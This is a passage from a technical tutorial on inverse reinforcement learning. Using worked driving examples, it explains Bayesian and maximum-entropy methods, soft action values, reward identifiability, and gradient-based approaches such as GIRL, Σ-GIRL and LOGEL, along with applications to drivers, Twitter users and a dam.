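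Behavioural cloning with a linear softmax has no step 2, which takes a lot of computation because every change of weights means solving the whole decision problem again. By solving it, the reward-based model can predict what she would do in places she rarely visits, where a cloned policy has few examples to go on.

Step 5 requires the derivative of the policy with respect to the reward weights. Neu and Szepesvári (2007), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, derive it:

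$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta} = \beta\Big(\mu(s,a) - \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\,\mu(s,b)\Big), \qquad \mu(s,a) = \frac{\partial Q^*(s,a)}{\partial \theta}.$$

This is the log-probability gradient again, with the derivative of $Q^*$ in place of the action's features. They show that the derivative satisfies a Bellman equation of its own. For a reward that is linear in features $x(s,a)$, the equation is

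$$\mu(s,a) = x(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mu(s', b^*)\big],$$

where $b^*$ is the best action in the next state. So $\mu(s,a)$ is the *feature expectations* of taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards, meaning the expected discounted total of each feature.

In the example, overtaking now has a total of 0 minutes and 1 unit of risk, and waiting has a total of 2 minutes and 0.5 units of risk. If the driver overtakes now, the gradient is about (−1.29, 0.32). Adding a tenth of the gradient to the weights changes them to −0.33 per minute and −1.97 per unit of risk, which raises the probability of overtaking now from 35% to 42%.

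The derivative jumps wherever the best plan changes. With a weight of −0.2 per minute, a risk weight below −3.2 makes it better to follow the lorry into town, and the totals for waiting jump from (2, 0.5) to (10, 0). Neu and Szepesvári prove that the weights where such breaks occur have measure zero, so a gradient search almost never lands exactly on one. The breaks arise because each $Q^*$ is the highest of several linear functions of the weights, one for each plan. For the same reason, the log-likelihood is not concave in general, and the search can stop at a local maximum. The linear softmax policies fitted earlier do not have this problem.

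Neu and Szepesvári use natural gradients, instead of plain ones, to minimise the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the expert's observed frequencies. If the model gives an action a probability of one in a million and the expert took it once in a hundred times, the mismatch adds very little to the squared error, but the log-likelihood penalises it heavily.

### A distribution over rewards

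A search for the best weights returns a single reward even when many others fit almost as well. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead start from a prior probability for each reward function $R$ and update it by Bayes' theorem:

$$P(R \mid \text{record}) \propto P(R) \prod_i \frac{\exp(\beta Q^*(s_i,a_i;R))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta Q^*(s_i,b;R))}.$$

Suppose the driver overtakes in nine of ten encounters, with $\beta = 1$ and no later consequences. Before seeing these choices, the analyst thinks the gap in value to the driver between overtaking and staying behind is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. After the ten encounters, the probabilities of these gaps are 1%, 19%, 44% and 36%. The most probable gap is 2, but 3 is nearly as probable.

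A machine can act on the driver's behalf without settling on one of these rewards. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the optimal policy for the mean of the distribution over rewards. The proof relies on the value of any fixed policy being linear in the reward.

The prior lets the analyst include outside knowledge. A Laplace prior suits problems in which most states have negligible reward, and a Beta prior suits planning tasks, in which a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones. Ng and Russell's original algorithm is a special case, since it returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior when the expert is optimal and the analyst knows her full policy.

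The posterior has no convenient formula, so the PolicyWalk algorithm draws samples from it. It proposes random moves between neighbouring reward functions on a grid and accepts each move with a probability that depends on how probable the new reward is relative to the current one. It also keeps track of the current optimal policy, because a small change in the reward usually leaves that policy optimal or nearly so, and the algorithm can then avoid solving the problem from scratch.

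The paper's proof that the sampler converges quickly treats the softmax denominators as a constant and drops them, although they depend on the reward. For the driver, the remaining expression increases with the values of both overtaking and staying behind. If both values have the same upper limit, the most probable reward puts both at that limit, so the driver appears to have no preference. An implementation therefore has to keep the denominators.

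Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. One simulated expert had stopped learning slightly too early, and another planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. The method's estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the resulting policies lost less reward. Neither expert chose actions exactly by a softmax, so the method worked despite at least these two departures from its assumptions.

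Computation has been the main obstacle since. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) noted that researchers had demonstrated the Bayesian approach only in relatively simple environments, such as small problems with discrete states. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar and colleagues (2024) present ValueWalk, a sampler that proposes action values and calculates the reward from them. This takes much less computation than calculating action values from a reward. ValueWalk scales better than PolicyWalk and handles continuous states.

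### Several intentions

A driver may be in a hurry on Monday and relaxed on Sunday, and a single reward fitted to both days would describe neither day. In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) sort trajectories into groups and infer a reward for each, without knowing in advance which trajectories belong together.

Their method alternates between estimating the driver's mood on each trip and refitting the rewards. Suppose the current estimates are that she overtakes in 90% of encounters when hurried and 30% when relaxed, and that the two moods are equally common. On one trip she overtakes three times and stays behind once. The probability of this sequence is 0.073 if she is hurried and 0.019 if she is relaxed, so there is a 79% chance that she was hurried. The algorithm then refits both rewards, weighting this trip by 0.79 for the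 hurried reward and 0.21 for the relaxed one. It recalculates the probabilities with the new rewards and repeats.

For the refitting step they use their own algorithm, maximum likelihood IRL, which follows the five steps above except that it averages the values of later actions, weighted by their softmax probabilities, instead of taking the maximum. The scores are therefore not exactly $Q^*$, but they change smoothly with the weights, so the gradient has no jumps.

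In one of their small examples, an expert crosses a five-by-five grid once, from start to goal, by a shortest path that happens to avoid all the puddles. She may have picked this path at random from the many shortest ones. The algorithm nevertheless infers that puddles are worse than dry ground, because that makes her path more probable than the others. With only one trajectory, this inference is a guess that further crossings would confirm or correct.

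### A softmax over whole routes

The methods so far treat each action as a separate noisy choice. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applies the softmax to whole trajectories instead.

They start from an earlier result by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. If the reward is linear in the features, any policy with the same feature expectations as the expert earns the same expected reward, whatever the true weights are. An imitator can therefore match the expert's performance without knowing what she wants. But many different policies match the same totals, and the result does not say which to use. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution over trajectories with the highest entropy, because it adds no preferences beyond those the totals require. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution is

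$$P(\zeta) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\zeta'} \exp(\theta \cdot f_{\zeta'}),$$

where $f_\zeta$ is the total of each feature along trajectory $\zeta$. The weights $\theta$ enter the derivation as the multipliers that enforce the matching, and the analyst then interprets them as reward weights.

The gradient follows from the same algebra as for a linear softmax, with trajectories in place of actions. Averaged over the expert's recorded trajectories, it is

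$$\nabla_\theta L = \tilde{f} - \sum_{\zeta} P(\zeta)\, f_\zeta,$$

the expert's feature expectations minus the model's. If she loses fewer minutes than the model predicts, the weight on minutes lost becomes more negative. At the maximum the two sets of totals are equal, so maximum likelihood and feature matching give the same weights. The log-likelihood is concave, which removes the local maxima that can trap a search based on $Q^*$.

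The calculation uses two passes over the road network, which avoids the impossible task of listing every route through a city. For each junction, a backward pass from the destination adds up the exponentiated rewards of all routes from there to the destination. A forward pass from the origin then computes how often the model's routes use each road. Ziebart and colleagues used this method on a map of Pittsburgh with more than 300,000 road segments, where their model predicted taxi routes somewhat better than a softmax over $Q^*$.

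They illustrate the difference between the two models with three equally good routes. One route branches off at the first junction, and the other two separate later. Under the trajectory model, each route has a probability of one third. Under a softmax over $Q^*$, the early-branching route gets 50% and the others 25% each, because the driver first chooses between two equally good directions. On the return trip, the branching order and the probabilities are reversed.

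The imbalance can even make the worst route the most likely. If the early-branching route is worth 0.5 less than the others, then with $\beta = 1$ its probability is still 38%, compared with 31% for each of the other two. Under this model, an analyst who sees a driver take all three routes equally often would infer that she likes the early-branching one least.

But the trajectory model has the red bus/blue bus problem. If three routes have equal reward and two of them differ only in a trivial detail, those two together get twice the probability of the third.

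### Drivers who seem to choose their luck

That derivation assumed that each action has only one possible outcome. This is nearly true on a road map, where a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left, but overtaking on a blind bend could end in a safe pass or a collision.

Suppose overtaking there has a 50% chance of success, worth 2, and a 50% chance of a collision, worth −10. Staying behind is worth 0. Overtaking is worth −4 on average, so a softmax over expected values with $\beta = 1$ gives it a probability of 1.8%.

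For random outcomes, the 2008 paper multiplies each trajectory's exponentiated reward by the probability of its chance events. It presents this as an approximation for cases where the randomness has little effect on behaviour. Here overtaking has a weight of $0.5e^{2} + 0.5e^{-10} = 3.69$ and staying behind has a weight of 1, so the driver's predicted probability of overtaking is 79%. Making the collision a hundred times worse leaves this figure unchanged, because the collision term is already close to zero.

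In Gleave and Toyer's explanation of the error, the agent can choose its outcome by incurring a "log cost". A successful overtaking manoeuvre has an extra log cost of $\ln 2 = 0.69$ because it happens only half the time, and a reward of 2 easily outweighs that. In reality, drivers can't choose whether the manoeuvre succeeds.

This matters for inference because real drivers are cautious on blind bends. Suppose the analyst observes that this driver overtakes 1.8% of the time, and fits the trajectory model to her behaviour. If successful overtaking is worth 2, no collision penalty, however large, can produce so low a rate. The model fits only if success is worth −3.3 or less to her, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that she dislikes getting past the lorry, when she actually fears a collision.

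The 2008 paper also gives an exact version of its distribution, which usually takes too much computation to be practical. That version averages over possible outcomes, applying the softmax for each one as if it were already known. It gives overtaking a probability of 44%, mostly from cases where the attempt would succeed. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, point out that the model mistakenly lets future states influence earlier actions, although the agent learns those states only after acting.

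The flaw may have affected a comparison by Babeş-Vroman and colleagues. They tested seven methods on a 16-by-16 grid in which every move had a 30% chance of causing a random transition. With 30 or more demonstrations, their maximum-likelihood method earned the most reward, and maximum-entropy IRL lagged behind. They suggest that maximum-entropy IRL needs demonstrations longer than the 60 steps they used, but the random transitions could also explain its poorer performance.

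### Causal entropy and soft action values

The correction in the 2010 paper, which Ziebart (2010) develops further in his thesis, changes which entropy the analyst maximises. *Causal entropy* counts only the uncertainty in each action given what the agent knows when choosing it:

$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The entropy of whole trajectories includes the environment's randomness as well as the policy's, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes, as in the blind bend example. Causal entropy excludes the environment's randomness. When outcomes are certain, the two entropies are equal and the two methods are equivalent.

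The analyst again looks for the policy with the highest entropy among those that match the expert's feature expectations. Each reward weight is the Lagrange multiplier on one matching condition, so for given weights the problem is to maximise expected reward plus causal entropy. We can solve it backwards from the end of the task. In the last step, the optimal policy is a softmax over the rewards, and the state's value is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated rewards. For the step before, we add each action's reward to the expected value of the next state and apply the same formulas to these sums. Repeating this gives the soft Bellman equation that Pitis derives from axioms, with $\theta \cdot x(s,a)$ as the reward. With $\beta = 1$, the policy is $\pi(a \mid s) = \exp(Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) - V^{\text{soft}}(s))$, where $Q^{\text{soft}}$ is the soft action value and $V^{\text{soft}}$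 is the soft state value.

The average over outcomes now comes before the exponential. Overtaking on the blind bend has a soft value of −4 and a probability of 1.8%, and a worse collision would lower that probability further.

The gradient is again the expert's feature totals minus the model's feature expectations. In the discounted log-likelihood of a record, each step contributes $Q^{\text{soft}} - V^{\text{soft}}$. The values of successive states cancel, leaving the expert's total reward minus the soft value of the starting state, and the derivative of that soft value is the model's feature expectations. Gleave and Toyer point out that the cancellation is exact only if the chance events in the record occur at their true rates. In a short record they may not, and a driver who had a run of good luck will have misleading totals.

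Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also show that, among policies that match the expert's features, the one with maximum causal entropy has the smallest worst-case logarithmic loss when predicting the expert's actions. They tested the method on a simulated helicopter, using five 100-step flights generated by adding noise to an optimal hovering controller. No cost function makes such flights optimal, and a method that looked for one produced poor controllers. The controller that was optimal for the cost learned by maximizing causal entropy performed at least as well as the demonstrations.

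The expert need not enjoy randomness, because the entropy can represent either the analyst's caution about unobserved preferences or part of what the expert maximises, and the formulas are the same. Under the first reading, the weights begin as multipliers in the analyst's problem, so it is less certain that they can be interpreted as reward weights. Gleave and Toyer consider this interpretation "(somewhat) justified" because the recursion closely resembles ordinary planning.

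### Two doors

Soft action values and $Q^*$ can rank two actions differently, even in a small deterministic problem. Door A leads to a room with one available action, worth 1. Door B leads to a room with four actions, worth 0.5 each. There is no discounting, and $\beta = 1$.

| | Value of door A | Value of door B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Q^*$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Soft action values | 1 | 0.5 + ln 4 = 1.89 | 0.29 |

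Under $Q^*$, only the best action behind each door matters. Soft values give door B a bonus because it offers four equally good actions. This bonus is $\ln 4 = 1.39$ at $\beta = 1$. The trajectory model agrees with the soft values here, because four of the five possible paths go through door B. The bonus is $\ln 4/\beta$ in general, so it shrinks as $\beta$ grows, and at $\beta = 2.77$ the soft model chooses each door half the time.

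An analyst who assumes the wrong one of these models will misjudge what the expert values. Suppose the expert takes door A 62% of the time. Under $Q^*$, the action behind A is worth 0.5 more to her than each action behind B. Under soft values it must be worth 1.89 more, because the soft value of door B includes a bonus for having four actions to choose from. If she takes door A 29% of the time and the soft model is true, an analyst using the $Q^*$ model will wrongly conclude that she prefers the actions behind B.

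The right model depends on whether the four actions are real alternatives for the chooser. Someone who hasn't decided what to eat has a reason to go to a street with four restaurants, but four identical doors into the same restaurant don't give them a reason to go there.

### The same model in economics

Economists had already given a reason why having four options might be worth more than having one. In 1987 John Rust modelled how Harold Zurcher, head of maintenance at a bus company, decided when to replace engines. In such *dynamic discrete choice* models, the agent makes no mistakes. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) describes the standard version. In each period, every action has an extra payoff $\varepsilon_a$ that the agent sees and the analyst does not, and the agent takes the action with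 the highest $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon_a$.

If the extra payoffs are independent across actions and periods and follow the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are a softmax over $Q$, as in the random utility derivation. To get from there to soft values, we need the average payoff of the *best* action. With $\beta = 1$ and $S = \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, the probability that every total falls below $x$ is

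$$\prod_a \exp\left(-e^{Q(s,a) - x}\right) = \exp\left(-S e^{-x}\right).$$

This is a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\log S$. If the extra payoffs average zero, the best action has an expected payoff of $\log S$. An agent who plans ahead uses $\log S$ as the value of the next state, which gives the soft Bellman equation again. With the same reward and discount factor, Rust's agent and the entropy-maximising one choose each action with the same probability in every state, so nobody can tell from their choices which agent made them.

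The two stories still differ on how well the agent does. In the economic one, door B is worth 1.89 on average, because one of the four actions will usually have a good extra payoff that day and the agent can see which. This gives a reason for the value of choice that Pitis assumes. If the randomness comes from mistakes instead, the agent who goes through door B gets 0.5.

### Which rewards the data can identify

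Suppose the soft model is exactly right and the analyst has unlimited data. The reward is still not determined. Take any function $c(s)$ of the state and change the reward to

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + c(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[c(s')].$$

Every soft action value in state $s$ then rises by the same amount, $c(s)$, and the softmax cancels it. Van der Laan and colleagues state the converse, that every reward that produces the same policy has this form. The scale of the reward is also ambiguous, so analysts set $\beta = 1$. They usually take the discount factor as known.

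The logarithm of the policy is one reward in this family, and finding it requires no planning. With $R(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$, the exponentials in each state add up to 1, so every state has a soft value of zero and the resulting policy is $\pi$. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses this as its starting point. Behavioural cloning therefore already yields a reward that fits perfectly, but this reward does not show what the expert was planning for.

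The ambiguity matters more for some questions than for others. The table compares three rewards that all reproduce the soft model's behaviour at the two doors. The second assigns 0.25 to door A, −0.25 to door B and zero to the actions in the rooms.

| Probability of door A | As observed | Two of the four actions removed | Rooms swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 29% | 45% | 71% |
| Zero average reward in every state | 29% | 45% | 87% |
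| Logarithm of the policy | 29% | 45% | 29% |

Removing options doesn't change where the doors lead, so all three rewards give the same prediction. Van der Laan and colleagues prove in general that any reward in the family gives the right difference in value between two policies, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. It also gives the right prediction for an agent who adapts to a smaller set of actions. Swapping the rooms does change where the doors lead, so the prediction depends on which reward the analyst picked. The logarithm of the policy, for example, attaches the preference to the doors rather than the rooms, so it predicts no change.

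To single out one reward, the analyst has to add a *normalisation*. Both papers use the condition

$$\sum_a \nu(a \mid s)\,R(s,a) = g(s) \quad \text{in every state},$$

where $\nu$ is a chosen reference policy and $g$ a known function. Several familiar assumptions take this form:

- **A known action.** One action in each state has a known reward. Economists often set the reward of doing nothing, or of keeping the status quo, to zero. The reference action may differ between states.
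- **A known average.** The plain average reward over the actions in each state is known, and is usually set to zero.
- **A known policy value.** The total value of following some reference policy, such as standard medical care, is known from every state.
- **Observed outcomes.** A separate data set shows the average reward that people following the reference policy receive in each state, even if it does not record their actions.

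Any one of these conditions is enough to determine the reward. If two rewards in the family satisfy the condition, their difference averages to zero under $\nu$, which means $c(s)$ equals $\gamma$ times the average of $c$ in the next state. The largest absolute value of $c$ is then at most $\gamma$ times itself. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, $c$ is zero everywhere and the two rewards are the same.

But a normalisation picks out the expert's actual reward only if that reward satisfies it. The middle row of the table satisfies a valid normalisation and still mispredicts the swap, because the true rewards do not average zero in each room. Restricting the form of the reward can also narrow the possibilities enough to determine the prediction. If the analyst knows that neither door has any reward of its own, the analyst can only vary the rewards by adding one constant to the actions in both rooms,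 and every such reward predicts 71%. Assuming that the reward is linear in a few features often has the same effect, without the analyst stating a normalisation.

### Classification, regression and confidence intervals

Once the analyst has chosen a normalisation, there is no need for the loop that proposes weights and solves the decision problem again and again. The method in the 2025 paper, GenPQR, recovers the reward in three steps:

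1. Fit a classifier to the expert's choices and take the logarithm of its probabilities.
2. Estimate the ordinary action values $Q$ of the reference policy $\nu$, using $\log \pi(a \mid s) - g(s)$ as the reward.
3. Compute $R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_b \nu(b \mid s)\,Q(s,b) + g(s)$.

With a zero average in every state, the observed log-probabilities are −1.23 for door A and −0.35 for door B. The action behind A has a log-probability of 0, and each action behind B has a log-probability of −1.39. Step 2 therefore gives values of −1.23 for door A and −1.73 for door B. Subtracting their average leaves 0.25 and −0.25, the reward in the middle row of the table. The equation in step 2 is linear, with no maximum and no log-sum-exp, so standard regression methods can solve it.

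The paper compares GenPQR with an earlier method, DeepPQR, which requires one reference action with a known reward and learns part of its estimate only from cases where the expert took that action. In a simulation with 40 available actions, the expert took the reference action about 800 times, compared with 6,400 times when there were few actions. DeepPQR's mean squared error in the reward rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. With 20 actions, adding 5,000 trajectories that recorded outcomes but not actions reduced the error from 0.44 to 0.21. The simulated experts followed the soft model exactly, so these results measure only estimation error.

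The method is still weak on rare actions because it relies on the logarithm of each action's probability. A classifier can easily confuse one chance in a thousand with one in two thousand, which changes the log-probability by 0.69, more than the true gap between the two rooms. The paper's error bound grows as the expert becomes more consistent, and the paper suggests keeping the estimated probabilities away from zero. An expert who almost never errs is therefore hard to learn from, as with the linear softmax.

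Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus add confidence intervals in a paper first posted in December 2025 and revised in November 2026. Economists have long had such intervals for models that fix the form of the reward and estimate only a few parameters, such as the cost of a new engine, but the intervals can be wrong if the form is wrong. Flexible machine-learning methods don't fix the form, but they smooth their estimates, and the resulting bias carries over into anything computed from them.

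The estimator first uses the fitted policy and transition probabilities to calculate the quantity of interest, such as how much the expert would gain under another policy. It then adds a correction, averaged over the data, that cancels the leading part of the bias. The remaining bias consists mainly of products and squares of the estimation errors, so even with moderately accurate fits, the final error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trajectories. The theory requires every action to have a probability above some positive minimum. The intervals account for sampling error under the soft model, but not for the possibility that the expert chooses in some other way.

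## Using policy gradients and critics to learn from expert data

The methods in the previous section assume that an expert chooses actions by a softmax over values. Researchers have also adapted actor-critic methods to expert data, and these methods do not need that assumption. They use softmax policies only to describe the expert's behaviour or to control a learner that imitates it.

### Rewards that leave nothing to improve

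If a driver already has the best policy available to her, no small change in its weights can raise her expected reward, so the policy gradient is zero. Pirotta and Restelli (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization*, use this condition in reverse. Their algorithm, GIRL (gradient inverse reinforcement learning), looks for a reward that makes the gradient vanish at the expert's policy:

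1. Fit a differentiable policy, such as a linear softmax, to the expert's actions by behavioural cloning.
2. Estimate how the expected total of each reward feature changes with each policy weight.
3. Find reward weights for which these changes cancel.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights $\omega_i$, and $\psi_i(\theta)$ is the expected discounted total of feature $i$, the condition is

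$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_i \omega_i\, \nabla_\theta \psi_i(\theta) = 0.$$

Suppose the policy has a single weight, and increasing it makes the driver more willing to overtake. The reward features are time saved and safety. A small increase in the policy weight raises expected time saved at a rate of 2 and lowers expected safety at a rate of 6, so the feature gradients are (2, −6). With reward weights of (0.75, 0.25), the gradient of expected reward is 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 6 = 0. With reward weights of (0.5, 0.5), it would be −2, so the driver could have increased her expected reward by overtaking less.

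Step 2 needs only the recorded trajectories. The analyst multiplies the feature's value at each step by the sum of the log-probability gradients of all actions up to that step, discounts the product, sums over the steps and averages over trajectories. GIRL therefore needs no simulator and never solves the decision problem for a proposed reward. When the reward is linear, GIRL runs in a fraction of a second on small problems.

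A reward of zero everywhere would also satisfy the condition, so Pirotta and Restelli require the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. The analyst must then decide in advance whether each feature is desirable or undesirable.

Sometimes no permitted weights make the gradient zero. If the feature gradients were (2, 6), the driver could save time and improve safety by overtaking more, so no positive combination of the two could explain her policy. GIRL then returns the weights that give the smallest gradient, here (1, 0), as if she cared only about time. The result depends on the units: measuring time in seconds changes the gradients to (120, 6), and GIRL returns (0, 1), as if she cared only about safety. Pirotta and Restelli warn that the weights are reliable only when the remaining gradient is small.

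A zero gradient does not prove that the expert is optimal either. In *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli (2017) point out that the gradient is also zero at the worst possible policy and at saddle points. They therefore examine second derivatives as well, and choose a reward under which departing from the expert's policy lowers the expected return as much as possible. In a simulated taxi task, a softmax learner improved faster with their inferred reward than with the true one. Later work, including *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization* (2023), still starts from the zero-gradient condition.

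### Randomness as indifference

GIRL treats the expert as optimal among the policies that the chosen class can represent. Under this assumption, if her behaviour is random, either the randomness does not lower her expected return or the class contains no better policy, whereas a Boltzmann-rational model treats the same randomness as error.

The driver overtakes nine times in ten and otherwise stays behind, and neither action has later consequences. Under a softmax policy, the derivative of her expected reward with respect to the score for overtaking is 0.9 × 0.1 times the gap in value between the two actions, so it is zero only if the gap is zero. GIRL therefore infers that she is indifferent, while the Boltzmann-rational model with $\beta = 1$ infers a gap of 2.2.

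This can badly distort the inferred trade-offs. Suppose the driver on the three-lane motorway really is Boltzmann-rational, with $\beta = 1$ and reward weights of 1 on time saved and −1 on risk. She overtakes 66.5% of the time. An analyst who knows her policy exactly applies GIRL, with safety defined as minus the risk:

| Reward weights (time, safety) | Length of the gradient | Value of overtaking | Value of staying | Value of moving right |
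|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, rescaled: (0.50, 0.50) | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| GIRL's choice: (0.30, 0.70) | 0.008 | −0.11 | 0 | −0.30 |

GIRL does not select the true reward because the expert could earn more under it by choosing more consistently. The reward it selects instead makes her favourite action slightly worse than staying where she is. The remaining gradient is tiny, so the analyst cannot tell from it that the reward is wrong.

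Modelling an expert as Boltzmann-rational can lead to the opposite mistake. The program that chose a following distance using only one feature had reached the best policy its class allowed. Its policy gradient under the true reward is therefore zero, and that reward passes GIRL's test, but we would misjudge the program's aims if we assumed it was Boltzmann-rational. The right model depends on whether the expert could have behaved more consistently.

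The choice of policy class also determines how many rewards make the policy gradient zero. With one policy weight and three reward features, this condition gives only one equation for two unknown proportions, so many rewards usually fit. Metelli and colleagues show that a richer class rules out more rewards, because the gradient must be zero in more directions. But even a class with a separate weight for every state and action leaves one number per state undetermined.

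Those remaining rewards are not much use if the expert takes every action at least some of the time. When each action has its own score, a zero gradient means that no action is better than any other in any state she visits. The only rewards left have the form $c(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[c(s')]$, the same ambiguity as in the soft model, and every policy earns the same total under them. So a highly flexible softmax can describe her behaviour perfectly and still imply that her choices don't matter. With a simpler policy class, the rewards can still favour some actions, but only if some of her randomness is explained by the limits of the class.

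### Allowing for noisy gradients

With a finite record, the estimated gradients rarely cancel exactly, and some are much noisier than others. Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues (2020), in *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions*, take this into account in an algorithm called Σ-GIRL. It looks for reward weights and a corrected set of feature gradients that cancel exactly, while keeping the corrections as plausible as possible given the estimation errors. If $\hat g(\omega)$ is the estimated gradient for reward weights $\omega$, and $C(\omega)$ is the covariance matrix of its error, this amounts to minimising

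$$\hat g(\omega)^\top C(\omega)^{-1}\, \hat g(\omega).$$

Suppose the driver's policy has two weights. The estimated feature gradients are (2, −6) for the first policy weight, which imply reward weights of (0.75, 0.25), and (3, −3) for the second, which imply (0.5, 0.5). GIRL returns (0.66, 0.34), which lies between them. If the errors in these estimates are independent and five times as large for the second pair, Σ-GIRL returns weights close to (0.75, 0.25). However, Σ-GIRL's objective can have several local minima, whereas GIRL's is convex.

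Σ-GIRL also gives a likelihood for each expert's data under a proposed reward, which can be used to group experts by their aims. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues use a similar procedure, but theirs assumes softmax choices and has to solve the decision problem repeatedly.

Ramponi and colleagues compared the two methods on a grid with puddles. Some simulated agents walked straight through the puddles, while others went round them on one side or the other. Σ-GIRL grouped the agents more accurately than the older method, and it took one to two seconds rather than at least a minute. The agents' actions were continuous, so the older method had to use a discretised version of them. Σ-GIRL could not recover the right weights from an agent that always went round the same side, but it could when that agent's data were combined with data from an agent that went round the other side. Two policies with the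 same aim impose different conditions on the reward, and together these conditions can determine it.

### Drivers, Twitter users and a dam

Researchers have applied Σ-GIRL to people driving on a simulated three-lane highway. Ten people each drove 50 stretches of 40 seconds, about 5.5 hours in total. The record shows, ten times a second, whether the driver stayed in lane, moved left or moved right. The three reward features penalised leaving the lane to the right unused when it was free, changing lanes, and being close to the vehicle in front. The last feature also stood for speed, because the car slowed down automatically when it came too close.

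The researchers modelled each driver's policy as a neural network with eight hidden units and a Boltzmann output, which is a linear softmax over features that the network learns. Simpler models could not predict the drivers' actions accurately, and more complex ones were not much better than the eight-unit network. The network predicted most drivers well, but one responded less predictably to the traffic.

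Because lane changes were so rare, the training data included repeated copies of them. The zero-gradient condition applies to the policy the driver actually followed, but a network trained on this data will change lanes more often than she did unless someone corrects for the repetition.

With the number of groups set to four, the algorithm separated the drivers as follows:

| Drivers | Behaviour | Main aims inferred |
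|---|---|---|
| 3 | Kept right and overtook slow vehicles | Using the right lane, with some weight on a clear road ahead |
| 5 | Drove fast and rarely used the right lane | A clear road ahead |
| 1 | Tended to keep right but changed lanes seldom and late | A separate balance of the three aims |
| 1 | Moved right as soon as possible | Using the right lane |

When the researchers allowed more groups, the extra ones had weights close to those of existing groups. Policies cloned from one driver often failed to predict others in the same group, which fits the idea that people can pursue the same aim in different ways. The drivers' true reward weights were unknown, so the researchers checked the groups indirectly, finding that each group's members scored higher than other drivers under that group's inferred reward. This check is only partly independent, because the algorithm had fitted the groups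 and rewards to the same driving data.

Ramponi and colleagues had earlier studied 14 Twitter accounts, treating each tweet that a user saw as a choice between reposting it and ignoring it. Their method divided the accounts into three groups. One group consisted of a bot, a company and two human resources managers, and had 78% of its reward weight on the popularity of reposted tweets. The data did not show which tweets a user had seen, so the researchers assumed that users had a 1% chance of seeing each tweet from an account they followed.

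A third application covers the operation of the dam on Lake Como in Italy from 1946 to 2010. The operator must balance flooding around the lake against the water needs of farmers downstream. The amount of water released is continuous, so the researchers modelled the operator's policy as a normal distribution instead of a softmax, with a mean that was linear in measurements such as the lake level. They fixed the variance, so the method could not treat the operator's variability as indifference.

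They also let the reward change over time. Flood control had 94% of the weight from 1989 to 2002, after a record flood in 1987. From 2003 to 2010, a period with severe droughts, the weight moved to drought risk (59%) and water supply (41%). These shifts match the history well, but the researchers chose the number of periods partly because the result was easy to interpret. In all three applications, they also found that a poor choice of reward features tended to put all the weight on a single feature, as in the example with gradients (2, 6).

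### Watching someone improve

GIRL goes wrong if the expert is still learning, because her gradient is not yet zero. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, use the improvement itself as evidence. Their algorithm, LOGEL, assumes that the learner moves her policy weights along the gradient of her own expected reward:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha_t \sum_i \omega_i\, \nabla_\theta \psi_i(\theta_t),$$

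where $\alpha_t$ is the size of step $t$. If the observer knows the policies and step sizes, the only unknowns are the reward weights, and ordinary least squares can estimate them.

Suppose a new driver's feature gradients for time saved and safety are (2, −6) at first and (1, −5) after one update. Her policy weight rises by 0.12 and then by 0.04, both with a step size of 0.1. The reward weights must satisfy $2\omega_1 - 6\omega_2 = 1.2$ and $\omega_1 - 5\omega_2 = 0.4$, which gives (0.9, 0.1). Applying GIRL to her first policy, as if it were already optimal, would give (0.75, 0.25). This puts too much weight on safety because she had not yet learned to overtake as often as she would like.

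In practice, the observer sees only what the learner does, so LOGEL first clones a policy from each stage of learning and estimates the feature gradients. It then alternates between estimating the step sizes and the reward weights. When the step sizes are unknown, the observer learns only the direction of each update. In the one-weight example, that direction is just a plus sign, so the observer needs a policy with more weights to learn much.

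Watching more of the learner's updates reduces some of the error, but not the bias from poorly estimated gradients. This bias made little difference in Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli's experiments on a small grid. They tested LOGEL on four kinds of learner, only one of which followed the policy gradient directly, and LOGEL recovered the rewards of all four. An earlier method by Alexis Jacq and colleagues, which assumes that the learner improves by soft policy updates, failed on the policy-gradient learner.

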